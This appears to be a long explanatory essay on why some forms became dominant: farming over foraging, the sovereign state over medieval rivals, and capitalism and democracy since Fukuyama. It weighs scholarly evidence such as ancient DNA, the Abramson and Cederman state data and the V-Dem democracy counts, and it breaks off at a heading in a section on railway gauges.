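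The figure of 3,000 years describes how long ancestry survived, not how long foraging did. Europeans today have roughly 10% to 15% forager ancestry, but hardly any of them live by foraging. Many of the wetland people, by contrast, had as much farmer as forager ancestry but ate mostly wild food. DNA can show people's ancestry, but archaeologists need bones, seeds and tools to find out how they lived.

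The wetland population lost its distinctive ancestry around 2500 BCE, as people linked to the Bell Beaker culture appeared in the region. Only 13% to 18% of the Bell Beaker people's ancestry was local, and the rest came from groups further east. Some of their descendants or close relatives then crossed to Britain and replaced 90% to 100% of the existing population's ancestry. Quentin Bourgeois, an archaeologist on the study, told Leiden University (2026) that the region "has two faces", because it went its own way for thousands of years and then had a large influence on its neighbours.

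In Britain, the ancestry of one farming population almost entirely replaced that of another. The earlier Britons were descended from farmers who had arrived many centuries before, and the newcomers farmed too. The way of life stayed broadly the same, so this was not another case of farming replacing foraging. Olalde and colleagues do not know what caused the movement. It is also hard to tell how quickly it happened, because the earlier Britons cremated their dead and cremated bone rarely yields usable DNA.

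### How farming could win while making people less healthy

Farming may have spread even where it made people's lives worse. LaPolice and colleagues note that researchers have linked the shift to farming to poorer nutrition and more disease, both plausible effects of eating a few starchy crops and living in permanent villages close to animals and waste. Skeletons are hard to interpret as evidence for this, because a long illness marks the bones only if the person survives long enough for the marks to form. A cemetery full of damaged bones therefore does not always mean a sicker population than one without them.

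But even if farmers were clearly less healthy, they could still have outnumbered foragers. Suppose that forager women have four children each and half survive to become parents, so the population stays the same size. If farming women have six children each and only 37% survive, each couple leaves about 2.2 surviving children instead of 2, and the population grows by roughly 10% each generation. After 25 generations, or about 700 years, there are more than ten times as many farmers as at the start. These numbers are invented, but the example shows how a modest difference in births can outweigh a considerable difference in health.

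Farmers are likely to have more children than foragers. A foraging mother often has to carry her youngest child when she moves camp, which makes it hard to have children close together. A settled mother doesn't have this problem, and she can wean a baby earlier on porridge or animal milk. Farming also feeds far more people from the same land. LaPolice and colleagues assumed, from earlier research, that an area of land could support about twenty times as many farmers as foragers.

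These numbers also made it hard to go back. Once a valley held twenty times as many people as its wild food could support, most of them would have starved as foragers, though a single family might have managed if there was enough unfarmed land nearby. This resembles lock-in but is stricter in one respect, because the food shortage would have remained even if everyone had agreed to switch together. By then people also depended on a few crop species, as *Prehistoric Plant Exploitation and Domestication* points out, and each generation that farmed had less reason to learn how to live without them.

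Foragers sometimes gave way slowly. In *A three-population wave-of-advance model for the European early Neolithic* (Aoki, 2020), competition from foragers slows the farmers' advance. A slower advance still leaves farmers with the land, unless the land is poor for crops. In more recent centuries, states with large farming populations also took foragers' land by force, notably in Australia and much of North America.

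### Returns to foraging, and the foragers who remain

Some farming peoples returned to foraging. The clearest case is probably the Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand. Their Polynesian ancestors were farmers, but their tropical crops could not grow in the islands' cool climate, so the Moriori lived by fishing, hunting seals and gathering plants.

Prehistoric cases of farmers returning to foraging are much harder to establish. Olalde and colleagues mention returns to hunting, gathering and fishing in Scandinavia and the Baltic region after farming had arrived, but they also report that foragers with no farmer ancestry survived alongside farmers in Scandinavia until the early third millennium BCE. Where the remains of a fishing camp lie above those of a farming village, the farmers may have given up their fields, or they may have left and a different group moved in. DNA can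 help distinguish between these explanations, but only where there are skeletons from both periods. Even then, if farmers and foragers had already mixed, ancestry may not show whether a particular hunter's grandparents farmed or foraged.

The models provide little evidence about whether farmers returned to foraging. LaPolice and colleagues assumed in their main simulations that the children of farmers always farm. When they let the child of a farmer and a forager take up either parent's way of life, the pattern of ancestry was much the same. Their estimate of how much farming spread by learning is therefore more reliable, but ancestry on this scale is a poor way to detect returns to foraging. Such returns seem to have been local, and none reversed the spread of farming across a whole continent.

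Nobody has a reliable count of the people who live mainly by foraging today. Estimates of a few million generally count everyone in peoples with a foraging tradition, though many of them now also farm, herd animals, work for wages or buy food. The Hadza of northern Tanzania, one of the best-known foraging peoples, number a little over a thousand, and only a few hundred of them still get most of their food from the wild. Ten million foragers is almost certainly too high an estimate, and even that would be only about one person in 800 worldwide.

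Farming has almost completely displaced foraging as a way of life. Most remaining foragers live in places that are difficult to farm, such as deserts, dense tropical forests and the Arctic, and mining, logging and ranching have shrunk many of these niches.

Foraging has survived better as an activity than as a way of life. People with farms and supermarkets still hunt deer and pick mushrooms, and fishing fleets catch wild animals on an industrial scale. Farming came late to the sea, and wild fish remain a major source of food.

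## How the sovereign state became the only recognised political unit

Farming supported dense, settled populations that rulers could tax. For several thousand years rulers did so through many kinds of political organisation, including empires, city-states and feudal lordships. Today one kind, the sovereign state, holds nearly all the land. It has a bounded territory, a government with final authority inside it, and recognition from other states as their legal equal.

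Scholars have explained the sovereign state's success by war, by trade and diplomacy, and by imitation, but none of these seems to cover the whole period. War accounts fairly well for the growth of Europe's largest states, but not for the survival of the many small ones until Napoleon's time. Imitation probably mattered most in the twentieth century, when the sovereign state spread to the rest of the world.

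### The state's medieval rivals

In 1300 a European merchant might answer to a town, a bishop, a local lord and a king at once. In *Institutional Selection in International Relations* (1994), the political scientist Hendrik Spruyt compares the political units of the period by whether their authority stopped at a definite border and whether one ruler or body inside that border outranked all the others.

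| Unit | Examples | Definite borders? | One final authority inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign territorial state | France, England | Yes | Yes |
| City-state | Venice, Florence | Yes | Only partly |
| City league | The Hansa | No | No |
| Universal empire or Church | Holy Roman Empire, papacy | No | In theory |

The emperor and the pope each claimed authority over Christians everywhere. In Spruyt's view, both had lost their chance of ruling Europe by the early fourteenth century. The Hansa, a league of 160 to 200 trading towns, dominated the commerce of northern Europe. It signed treaties and fought wars but had no continuous territory and no ruler. In northern Italy, about a dozen city-states gradually took over two or three hundred self-governing towns, which kept many of their own powers.

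The cities were serious competitors. In the middle of the fifteenth century, Venice's revenue was 60% higher than France's and more than double England's. By some estimates Genoa could raise 40,000 men in 1295, while the French standing army numbered about 14,000 a century and a half later. The comparison overstates Genoa's relative strength, because it is much easier to raise a large levy in wartime than to keep a large army on the king's payroll every year. Still, an observer with these figures in 1450 would have had little reason to expect the kings to prevail.

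### War and taxes

The sociologist Charles Tilly summed up the best-known explanation in the phrase "war made the state, and the state made war". *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985) compares early rulers to racketeers, who create a danger and then charge people for protection from it. Tilly argues, roughly, that a lord who wants to defeat his neighbours needs soldiers, food and money, so he taxes the people he controls. To do this he needs collectors, accounts and courts, and he has to disarm or buy off local magnates who might keep the money for themselves. This strengthens his hold on his territory, which lets him raise more for the next war. None of these rulers set out to build a national state, and Tilly thinks few of them foresaw one.

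In 1522 Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris to fight for Milan. By 1595 the royal debt was 300 million francs, and when Louis XIV died in 1715 it was about 3 billion, roughly eighteen years of royal revenue.

If only large states could afford war as it became more expensive, small states should have disappeared. Tilly estimated that Europe had about 200 political units in 1500 and as few as 25 in 1918.

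Scott Abramson (2016), in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, tested this prediction by mapping European states from 1100 to 1790. He counted a unit as a state if it was free of foreign occupation, could levy taxes and had its own executive. Average size more than doubled between 1400 and 1790, from about 33,000 to 71,000 square kilometres, but a few very large states pulled the average up. The median fell from about 15,100 square kilometres in 1100 to about 290 in 1790, slightly smaller than Malta. Small states also lasted longer. Among states that had already survived for a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th. Abramson found no sign that this relationship changed during the centuries when artillery, fortresses and professional armies are supposed to have wiped out small states.

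This is strong evidence against a simple version of the war explanation, in which big states defeated small ones until only big ones remained. But the evidence depends on counting every state equally. The county of Nassau enters Abramson's data as one state in 1160, becomes two in 1255 and four after 1303, because its heirs kept dividing the inheritance. Splits like these lower the median but are little evidence of who controlled most of Europe.

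*War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) uses Abramson's own border data to measure how concentrated territory was. Its measure is the sum of s², where s is each state's share of Europe's territory. This equals the probability that two points chosen at random lie in the same state, so it would be 1 under a single empire and close to 0 if every village were independent. Between 1490 and 1790 it rose from 0.09 to 0.23, equivalent to going from eleven equal states to between four and five. Over the same period the number of states fell only from 263 to 215, so a few powers gained much more of the land while many tiny states survived.

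Cederman and colleagues then matched border changes to 346 wars between states. Prussia and Russia gained most of their new territory in war, while France gained slightly more in peace, and the Habsburgs owed much of their early expansion to marriage. Small states were more likely than large ones to disappear during wars, but less likely in peacetime, when one dynasty could inherit another's lands. States that had already conquered a lot tended to conquer more. Since wars don't happen at random, this doesn't prove that fighting caused the growth, though many of the transfers of territory appear in the peace treaties that ended the wars.

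War therefore explains the great powers reasonably well, but it doesn't explain why smaller states survived. Abramson attributes their survival to towns, because before mass conscription rich townspeople could hire soldiers as easily as a king could. He divided Europe into squares of 10,000 square kilometres and estimated that doubling a square's urban population added 0.4 to 0.9 states to it.

Independence may also help a town to grow, so a correlation alone would not show which caused the other. To address this, Abramson used slow changes in temperature that made land better or worse for wheat. These should affect the number of states only through the number of townspeople the land could feed. A good climate for wheat might also enrich rural lords directly, which would bias the result, but he calculates that the estimate would hold under a moderate bias of this kind.

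### Measures, law and treaties

Spruyt explains the outcome by what each kind of political unit could do for trade. The Italian merchants who learned to calculate with Western numerals did so partly because every city had its own money and measures. Trade was no easier further north, where England had hundreds of major measures with perhaps 25,000 local variants, northern France had about 300 codes of customary law, and France as a whole had some 300 mints. A lord could profit from manipulating his own coins and measures, so he had little reason to give them up unless someone above him insisted.

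Kings had the authority to impose common standards, and they had a reason to, because more trade meant more revenue. By the early fourteenth century the French crown had cut the number of mints to about thirty. English kings brought local disputes into royal courts. The Hansa tried to make each region adopt the measures of its leading town, but its Dutch members benefited from their own measures and ignored the instruction to follow Cologne. The Hansa's attempts at a common coinage also failed.

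The Hanseatic League was also hard to negotiate with. It made treaties as a whole, but each town then decided whether to ratify them. In 1437 the Prussian towns refused to sign a peace with England, yet the league insisted that they receive the English concessions. When English negotiators in the sixteenth century asked for a list of member towns so they would know whose ships had privileges, the league declined because it feared that England would make separate deals with its members. If a Hanseatic ship turned to piracy, the league could reply that it had no control over individual towns.

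According to Spruyt, rulers came to prefer dealing with units like their own, which had known borders and could bind their subjects. At the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, which ended the Thirty Years' War, the princes refused to recognise the Hanseatic League but admitted Bremen, Hamburg and Lübeck as individual cities. Military strength can't explain that choice, since the league was hardly weaker than one of its members.

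The argument's claim about measures seems the weakest. French kings issued edicts on weights and measures in 1508, 1540, 1557, 1575 and 1579, which suggests that the first did not work. France got uniform measures only with the metric system, more than a century after the Hansa's last assembly in 1669. Royal coinage and royal courts, by contrast, came early enough to have made a difference.

The argument about treaties is better, but it also has limits. By 1648 the Hansa was already in decline, partly because of new trade routes and the migration of herring, and Spruyt accepts that it would have been hard to exclude in its prime. The Dutch Republic and the Swiss Confederation are also difficult cases for him, because both began as leagues and left much power with their members, yet came out of the Westphalian settlement as independent states. Unlike the Hansa, they had more or less continuous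 territory and clear membership, so clear borders may have mattered more than a single final authority.

Abramson's data can't show whether the league or the state did better, because he counts the Hansa's self-governing towns as states. But the many small states that survived in his data are easier to reconcile with Spruyt's account than with one in which only military strength mattered, since even a tiny principality with a border and a prince could sign a treaty and keep it.

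*Economic Foundations of the Territorial State System* (Acharya and Lee, 2018) offers a less flattering reason for rulers to recognise each other. In its model, rulers compete to govern the same taxpayers, much as firms compete for customers, and this keeps taxes down. If they agree to stay on their own sides of a border, each can raise taxes. Mutual recognition then works like a cartel, and it could spread even where it served the population badly.

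### Copying the form

Sociologists use imitation to explain why a Pacific island that became independent in the 1970s has a finance ministry, a written constitution and a flag, which war and medieval commerce do little to explain. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) that organisations in the same field grow alike, often without becoming more efficient. They called this institutional isomorphism and described three pressures that produce it. Coercive pressure comes from those on whom an organisation depends, such as a lender that sets conditions. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because copying a successful neighbour is safer than experimenting. Normative pressure comes from professionals who have trained in the same way and carry the same ideas from job to job.

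DiMaggio and Powell wrote about organisations such as firms and schools, but others applied similar reasoning to states. In *World Society and the Nation-State*, Meyer, Boli and colleagues (1997) argue that many features of modern states come from worldwide models, not from local needs. They imagine an island society that outsiders have only just discovered. Whatever its customs, they argue, it would soon acquire a government with the usual ministries, recognition by other states, United Nations membership and official economic statistics.

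The model spreads easily because a government can adopt it on paper without reorganising society. *The World Polity and Political Culture* adds that countries that conform, and so look modern, may receive aid, loans and credit faster. Meyer and colleagues use the term "decoupling" for the gap that often follows between formal commitments and practice, as when a constitution guarantees schooling in districts that have no schools.

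A finance ministry is a poor test of the theory, because any government that spends money needs one. A science ministry in a country with hardly any scientists is better evidence, since local need can't easily explain it. The pressures can also combine, as they did in Japan after 1868. The new government modelled its constitution and legal codes on European ones, partly because it admired European power and partly because the Western states would not otherwise give up the unequal treaties they had imposed.

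Copying also began earlier than the theory's twentieth-century examples suggest. Spruyt describes German princes imitating the administration of territorial states, and Italian reformers looking to Frederick the Great and Catherine the Great as models. Imitation can explain why so many people with very different histories adopted the sovereign state after 1800, but not why it was the leading model by then.

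Adopting the sovereign state as a political form became much safer once states could get weapons and military support from a stronger patron. Before the twentieth century, in Tilly's view, a state that put little effort into war was likely to disappear. Later, such a state could survive with a patron's help, without the taxes and officials that earlier states had needed. This helps to explain how states with very little capacity can exist.

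### How many states there have been since 1816

The number of states over the past two centuries depends heavily on what counts as a state. The Correlates of War project, whose list many political scientists use, counts only 23 in 1816. For the period before 1920, it generally includes a state only if both Britain and France had diplomatic missions there. By that standard, the number of states has mostly risen.

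Ryan Griffiths and Charles Butcher built the International System(s) Dataset to include independent polities, many of them in Africa and Asia, that European diplomats ignored. By their broader definition, more than a hundred polities were independent in 1816. The number fell to very roughly half that by the early twentieth century, as Germany and Italy unified and the colonial empires conquered much of Africa and Asia. It rose again as those empires broke up, and the breakups of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia later added about twenty more. The United Nations had 51 members when it was founded in 1945 and has 193 now.

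The expansion of existing states and later decolonisation both helped the sovereign state to displace its rivals. In the nineteenth century, states absorbed kingdoms, confederations and sultanates that had governed themselves on other principles. In the twentieth, nearly all the colonies became sovereign states, although some of their leaders had hoped to form larger federations. The West Indies Federation lasted from 1958 to 1962, and the union of Senegal with what is now Mali broke up within months of independence in 1960.

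Europe followed a similar course on a different measure, the concentration index calculated by Cederman and colleagues. The index stayed above 0.3 throughout the nineteenth century, fell after the First World War, peaked briefly during the Second, and was down to 0.17 after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia collapsed. By that measure, Europe had not been so fragmented since the early seventeenth century. Cederman and colleagues suggest that nationalism and new norms against conquest caused this, and accept that Tilly's theory does not cover the period. The sovereign state was therefore still spreading when large size, its supposed military advantage, mattered less.

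Recognition as a sovereign state probably becomes more valuable as more states have it. When few of a ruler's neighbours were sovereign states, the ruler had little to gain from forming one. Now a people without a state has no vote at the United Nations, can't join most treaties and has difficulty borrowing abroad. This is close to lock-in, because a movement that wants self-government therefore asks for a state of its own, or for autonomy inside one, even if some other arrangement might suit it better.

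### Claims and control

Almost all of the world's land now belongs to a sovereign state. The main exceptions are Antarctica, where a treaty has suspended all territorial claims, and Bir Tawil, a patch of desert that neither Egypt nor Sudan claims because doing so would weaken its claim to a more valuable area nearby. Neither place has a permanent population.

If the relevant activity is governing, the share done by recognised states is harder to judge. Somalia has had a seat at the United Nations since 1960, but for much of the period since 1991 its government has controlled only part of the country, and clan elders, militias and Islamist courts have settled disputes and collected taxes in the rest. Somaliland, in the north, has run its own affairs since 1991 with almost no recognition. Taiwan governs about 23 million people effectively, though only about a dozen states recognise it. Nobody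 has a good worldwide estimate of how much governing happens outside recognised states, but it is certainly more than a political map shows.

But even these rivals mostly want to be states, so political aims vary far less than the ways people actually govern. Somaliland has a currency, a flag and a parliament, and has spent decades asking for recognition. Armed groups that control territory often set up courts and tax offices.

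The European Union is a more interesting exception, because its members are capable states that chose to give up some of their authority. The Union negotiates trade agreements on their behalf, its law takes precedence over national law in the areas it covers, and most members share a currency. It is a little like the Hansa, but it largely fixes the defects that Spruyt describes, since outsiders know exactly who belongs and a common court can rule against members that break the rules. But the members have pooled their sovereignty without abolishing it. They keep their own armies, most of their taxing powers and their seats at the United Nations, and they can leave, as Britain did in 2020.

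### Variety inside the common form

States are legally equal but differ enormously in population and form of government. India has about 1.4 billion people and Tuvalu about ten thousand, but each has one vote in the UN General Assembly. States can be monarchies, republics, federations or military dictatorships, and other governments usually recognise them whether or not they hold free elections.

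The displacement is much less complete when different kinds of state are counted separately. The large national state that Tilly set out to explain has not replaced small ones. Singapore, Monaco and San Marino are still city-states, and they have survived by meeting the same legal definition of a state as France.

Some of the state's medieval rivals also survive in limited roles. The Holy See, the government of the Catholic Church, exchanges ambassadors with most of the world's states, and since 1929 it has had its own territory, Vatican City, which covers less than half a square kilometre. The Sovereign Order of Malta, which descends from a crusading order and once ruled Malta, has diplomatic relations with more than a hundred states but no territory beyond a few buildings. Hamburg and Bremen, which the princes admitted in 1648 when they turned the Hansa away, are now federal states of Germany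 and still call themselves Hanseatic cities.

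## Capitalism and liberal democracy since 1989

States run their economies and choose their rulers in very different ways. A few months before the Berlin Wall fell, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (1989) argued in *Have We Reached the End of History?* that the contest of ideas over how to do both was probably ending. Communism was losing its believers in China and the Soviet Union, and he saw no other system with a serious claim to be better than liberal democracy and a market economy.

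The economic half of this argument has held up much better than the political half. Nearly every country now has a broadly capitalist economy. But by one prominent count, slightly more than half of countries are autocracies, and about three quarters of the world's people live in them.

### An ideal without rivals

History could end in Fukuyama's sense without every country becoming a liberal democracy. Societies only had to "end their ideological pretensions of representing different and higher forms of human society". He thought neither Russia nor China was likely to become liberal in the foreseeable future, and he expected ethnic violence and terrorism to continue.

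The idea comes from the German philosopher Hegel, as interpreted by Alexandre Kojève, a Russian émigré who taught in Paris in the 1930s. In this view, history is a series of struggles over how people should live, and each struggle comes from a contradiction that the existing order can't resolve, such as the one between master and slave. Hegel thought history had ended in 1806, when Napoleon defeated Prussia at Jena, because nobody could improve on the French Revolution's principles of liberty and equality. People still had to abolish slavery and extend the vote, but those reforms applied the same principles more widely.

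Fukuyama asked whether liberal societies still had any contradictions that another system could resolve. Fascism had promised national strength and brought ruin, which destroyed its appeal. Communism rested on the conflict between capital and labour, which he believed the West had settled. Among religions, only Islam offered a theocratic state as an alternative, and it had little appeal to non-Muslims. Most nationalist movements wanted independence but had no programme for organising society afterwards.

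Fukuyama's argument about class is the weakest of these. He accepts that the gap between rich and poor Americans may have grown, but he attributes inequality to culture and the legacy of slavery, and offers little evidence for ruling out the economic system as another cause.

He also predicted that the liberal ideal would govern the material world "in the long run", without saying how long that was. Forty years of authoritarian rule in one country would not refute a prediction this vague, but some of his more specific expectations can be checked. He thought the Chinese elite's children, many of whom were then studying in the West, would not be content to come home and run an undemocratic country. The Communist Party still rules China alone. He did better on Russia, warning that extreme nationalism might have a future there.

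### One economic system, two variants

In *With the US and China, Two Types of Capitalism Are Competing With Each Other*, an excerpt from his book *Capitalism, Alone* (2019), the economist Branko Milanovic argues that capitalism now has no rivals "except in very marginal areas with no influence on global developments". He calls an economy capitalist if firms produce for profit, they hire legally free workers, private owners hold most of the capital, and no central authority coordinates the whole. Capitalism used to coexist with slavery, serfdom, independent craftsmen and small farmers, and later with communist states that governed about a third of humanity. North Korea is now the usual example of a holdout, and Cuba is a less complete one.

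Capitalism's reach is hard to dispute, but Milanovic probably overstates its share of use. The International Labour Organization estimates that only a little over half of the world's workers are employees. Most of the others work for themselves or on a family farm, which is close to the small-scale production that he counts among capitalism's former rivals. These workers' share of output is much smaller than their share of the workforce, so his claim is stronger if the relevant activity is producing goods for sale.

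China matters most to the argument because it is so large and a communist party still governs it. According to a summary of the book on MAAW, a management and accounting website, the state's share of Chinese industrial output fell to a little over 50% by 1998 and slightly over 20% by 2015. On that evidence, China meets the definition, even though the state keeps much control over private firms.

Milanovic divides capitalism into two types. Liberal meritocratic capitalism developed in the West and combines markets with democracy and the rule of law. In political capitalism, which he finds in countries such as Vietnam, Singapore, Russia, Ethiopia and Rwanda, an authoritarian state guides the economy and the law does not firmly bind its officials. Political capitalism attracts political elites because it leaves them freer to act, and many ordinary people because it seems to promise fast growth,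 but it also depends on that growth. In an article excerpted by the Stone Center (2019), a research centre on inequality, Milanovic writes that political capitalism must be "permanently on its toes", whereas a liberal system can be more relaxed about temporary problems.

In his view, such divisions have often happened before. Christianity spread across the Mediterranean and then split into Western and Eastern churches. Islam divided into Sunni and Shia soon after its first conquests, and communism into Soviet and Chinese camps. The political scientist Samuel Huntington had already made a similar objection to Fukuyama in *No Exit* (1989), arguing that people who share an ideology often fight bitterly over which version of it is right.

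After one system defeats its rivals, competition among its variants is likely to resume. Supporters of different variants have a reason to cooperate while they face a common rival, and they lose that reason when the rival disappears. Switching between variants is also easier than switching between systems. A country with private firms and a stock market can copy China's capital controls without abolishing either.

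Milanovic's examples support a weaker claim than the one he makes. The formal break between the Western and Eastern churches came some seven centuries after Christianity won over the Roman Empire, and communism split without having displaced capitalism. So division doesn't seem to require victory, or to follow it quickly. The pattern is also partly true by definition, since any winner broad enough to cover the world will contain differences for people to compete over. Those differences can still matter a great deal. Milanovic thinks it unlikely that either variant of capitalism will take over the whole world. The main difference between them is how a country chooses and constrains its rulers, which is the political half of Fukuyama's claim.

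### Counting democracies

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. Its data come from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based in Gothenburg, Sweden. More than 4,200 experts rate countries on questions such as whether elections are free and fair, and usually five to ten of them answer each question for a country. A statistical model combines their answers and adjusts for some experts being harsher than others. The resulting scores place each country in one of four classes.

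| Type of government | Main features | Countries | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | 35 | 28% |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections, but too little fairness or freedom | 57 | 46% |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with adequate freedom of speech and association | 56 | 19% |
| Liberal democracy | The same, plus civil liberties and effective checks on the executive | 31 | 7% |

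The number of democracies rose from 36 in 1975 to a peak of 95 in 2016 and has since fallen slowly. Some countries are too close to the line between democracy and autocracy for the experts' ratings to place them with confidence, so Nord and colleagues estimate that there could be from 74 to 95 democracies.

The trend in liberal democracy since 1989 depends on whether one counts countries or people. On V-Dem's liberal democracy index, the average country is back to its 1995 level, about 10% below the 2012 peak but still higher than when Fukuyama wrote. Weighted by population, the average is back to its 1978 level and 30% below its peak, so the average person probably lives under a less democratic government than when Fukuyama wrote.

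India has a large effect on the population figures. According to Our World in Data, which uses the same classification, the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and India's 1.4 billion people are among those who lost them. If India still counted as a democracy, about 44% of the world's people would live in one, instead of 26%. India's classification is debatable because its elections remain competitive. In 2024 the governing party lost its parliamentary majority, although it stayed in power with allies' support.

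These figures give Fukuyama some support on the narrower question of ideals. The executive faces multiparty elections of some kind in 144 of the 179 countries and territories, including 57 autocracies. A ruler who rigs an election still seems to want the legitimacy that comes from winning one. But the number of closed autocracies, where the executive faces no multiparty election, rose from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025.

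### Is the decline real?

In a commentary printed with the report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators endorse the data but call some of the report's conclusions overstated. They prefer to weight countries equally, and they note that 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change in their liberal democracy score between 2024 and 2025. The large exception was the United States, which fell from 0.75 to 0.57 and was no longer classed as a liberal democracy.

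A more basic objection is that the experts' standards may have changed. V-Dem's model corrects for differences between raters, but it assumes that each rater's standards stay the same over time. Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, suggest that years of news about democratic decline may have led experts to judge the same conduct more harshly. They looked instead at facts that require little judgment. They found that ruling parties have lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and that winners' shares of the vote have, if anything, fallen. Leaders have not evaded term limits more often. Governments have jailed more journalists since the early 2000s, but fewer journalists have been killed for their work.

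Little and Meng accept that leaders may have turned to subtler methods, such as putting loyalists in charge of election commissions. They reply that leaders use these methods to stay in power, so incumbents should be losing less often if the methods were spreading and working. This argument is good but not decisive, because governments may also have become less popular over the same period, and the two effects could cancel out and leave the rate of defeat unchanged. The data also stop around 2020 or 2021, so they can't be used to tell whether later declines are real.

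*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* builds an alternative measure of democracy from observable features of countries and finds at most a modest decline in the average level.

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested the suspected bias on 334 of V-Dem's own experts. About half answered a question about the state of democracy worldwide before rating the trend in the country they knew best, and the rest answered in the opposite order. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), the first group rated their country's democracy at 0.31 on average and the second at 0.35, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The experts also rated the quality of local restaurants. Thinking about world democracy first lowered those ratings from 0.71 to 0.63, a statistically significant drop.

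Marquardt and colleagues, several of whom work on V-Dem, conclude that global pessimism is unlikely to be driving the measured decline. The experiment is reassuring but fairly weak evidence, because only about a fifth of V-Dem's experts took part and one survey question influences people much less than a decade of gloomy headlines. The margin of error is also so wide that the effect on democracy ratings could be as large as the effect on restaurants.

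In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, a reply to their critics, Little and Meng acknowledge that experts may have become harsher in their ratings and that objective measures may also miss some of the decline. That seems the most reasonable reading. The average country has probably become somewhat less democratic since the early 2010s, but by much less than the population figures suggest.

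### Why democracy spreads and retreats in waves

Richer countries are more often democracies. The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset argued in 1959 that development helps make countries democratic, partly by expanding education and the middle class. In *Modernization* (1997), Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi instead explained the correlation by arguing that countries become democratic at many levels of income and for many reasons, but democracy survives better in rich ones. They found that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975.

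Other researchers think income also helps to bring democracy about, but neither view explains the timing of democratization well. *Democracy Report 2026* counts 73 countries that were becoming more democratic in 1992 and only 18 in 2012. Incomes change far too slowly to account for that drop.

Carles Boix argues in *Democracy, Development, and the International System* (2011) that the effect of income on democracy depends on which powers dominate the world. Great powers tend to support governments that suit their alliances. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both protected friendly dictators, even in countries that were otherwise ready for democracy. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of those dictators lost their protector, and the United States had less reason to support the rest.

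Seva Gunitsky makes a related argument in *Aftershocks* (2017), linking waves of political change to sudden shifts in power between leading states, such as those after the two world wars and the fall of the Soviet Union. A rising power can impose its system by force, use trade and aid to reward countries that adopt it, or inspire imitation. The same process can favour dictatorship, as it did in the 1930s, when the Depression discredited the democracies while Germany recovered. Gunitsky argues that democratic waves partly reverse because countries with weak foundations for democracy adopt it in the excitement after a shock, and many of them revert when the outside pressure fades.

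This explanation fits the 1990s well, but a century contains only a handful of such shocks, so it is hard to rule out other explanations. Also, the latest democratic wave began in Portugal in 1974 and spread through southern Europe and Latin America well before Soviet power collapsed.

Autocrats can also learn from each other's failures. In *Diffusion-Proofing* (2013), Karrie Koesel and Valerie Bunce describe how Russian and Chinese leaders studied the uprisings that removed rulers in Georgia, Ukraine and the Arab world, and then acted to prevent similar ones at home, for example by restricting independent organisations and tightening control of the media. This is consistent with V-Dem's finding that media censorship is the most common tactic among governments that are becoming more autocratic, with 32 of 44 using it. Such learning explains less about countries such as Mali and Myanmar, where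 soldiers overthrew elected governments.

### Fukuyama's replies

Fukuyama has defended the core of his thesis but conceded much else. In *A Reply to My Critics* (1989), he argued that dramatic events would not refute him unless critics showed that they came from a systematic idea of justice presented as superseding liberalism. Ten years later, in *Second Thoughts*, he accepted the objection that history can't end while science continues, because biotechnology might one day change human nature.

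In a 2014 Wall Street Journal essay, Francis Fukuyama still thought liberal democracy had no real competitor as an ideal, and he named China as the most serious challenger. But he admitted he had underestimated how hard it is to build an effective state and how far an established democracy can decay. He told the Washington Post in 2017 that when he first wrote on the subject, he had no theory of how democracies could go backwards.

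Fukuyama was more confident in his 2022 Atlantic article, *More Proof That This Really Is the End of History*. He pointed to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's prolonged Covid lockdowns as the kind of mistakes governments make when one man holds power and nobody can safely contradict him.

This defence relies on how well governments perform, as did his earlier claim that defeat had discredited fascism. If failure can discredit an ideal, decades of rapid growth in China and the recent decline of democracy in the United States should also count against his thesis.

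## Railway gauges and keyboards

A technical standard can prevail in whole regions of the world but not everywhere, as liberal democracy has. Railway gauge, the distance between the two rails of a track, is probably the best-documented example. In 2000, 170 years after the first railway designed only for steam locomotives opened, the most common gauge was used on a little under 60% of the world's railways.

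Typewriter keyboards came much closer to a single standard, but economists have argued since the 1980s about whether a better layout lost. Both cases involve increasing returns, since a gauge or keyboard layout is more useful when more people use it. The main difference is that a railway only has to match the lines it connects with, so different regions can settle on different gauges.

### How one coalfield's gauge spread

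*Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* (Puffert, 2001) traces the most common railway gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches (1,435 mm), to a few coal lines near Newcastle in north-east England. George Stephenson tested early steam locomotives there in the 1810s, on track 4 feet 8 inches wide. For the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, he kept the familiar width but added half an inch to give the wheels more room. Rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Most railway engineers now think a somewhat wider gauge than Stephenson's would be best for general use, though the difference doesn't matter greatly.

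New lines that joined the Liverpool and Manchester copied its gauge so that trains could run from one line to the other. Stephenson and his pupils used it elsewhere in Britain, and other engineers considered it best practice. Belgium, France, Austria and several German and Italian states adopted it in the 1830s, often because they had hired British engineers or bought British locomotives.

Some engineers had begun to find the narrower gauge used elsewhere in Britain cramped. Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the Great Western Railway, west of London, with rails 7 feet apart, which became known as the broad gauge. He expected the region to exchange little traffic with the rest of the country. According to Network Rail's *Why the end of the gauge war didn’t standardise Britain’s railway*, passengers had a good journey on the broad gauge but had to change trains where it met the narrower one. After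 an inquiry in 1845, Parliament restricted the broad gauge's spread. The Great Western converted its lines to the narrower gauge between 1868 and 1892.

### Why Russia, Spain and India chose differently

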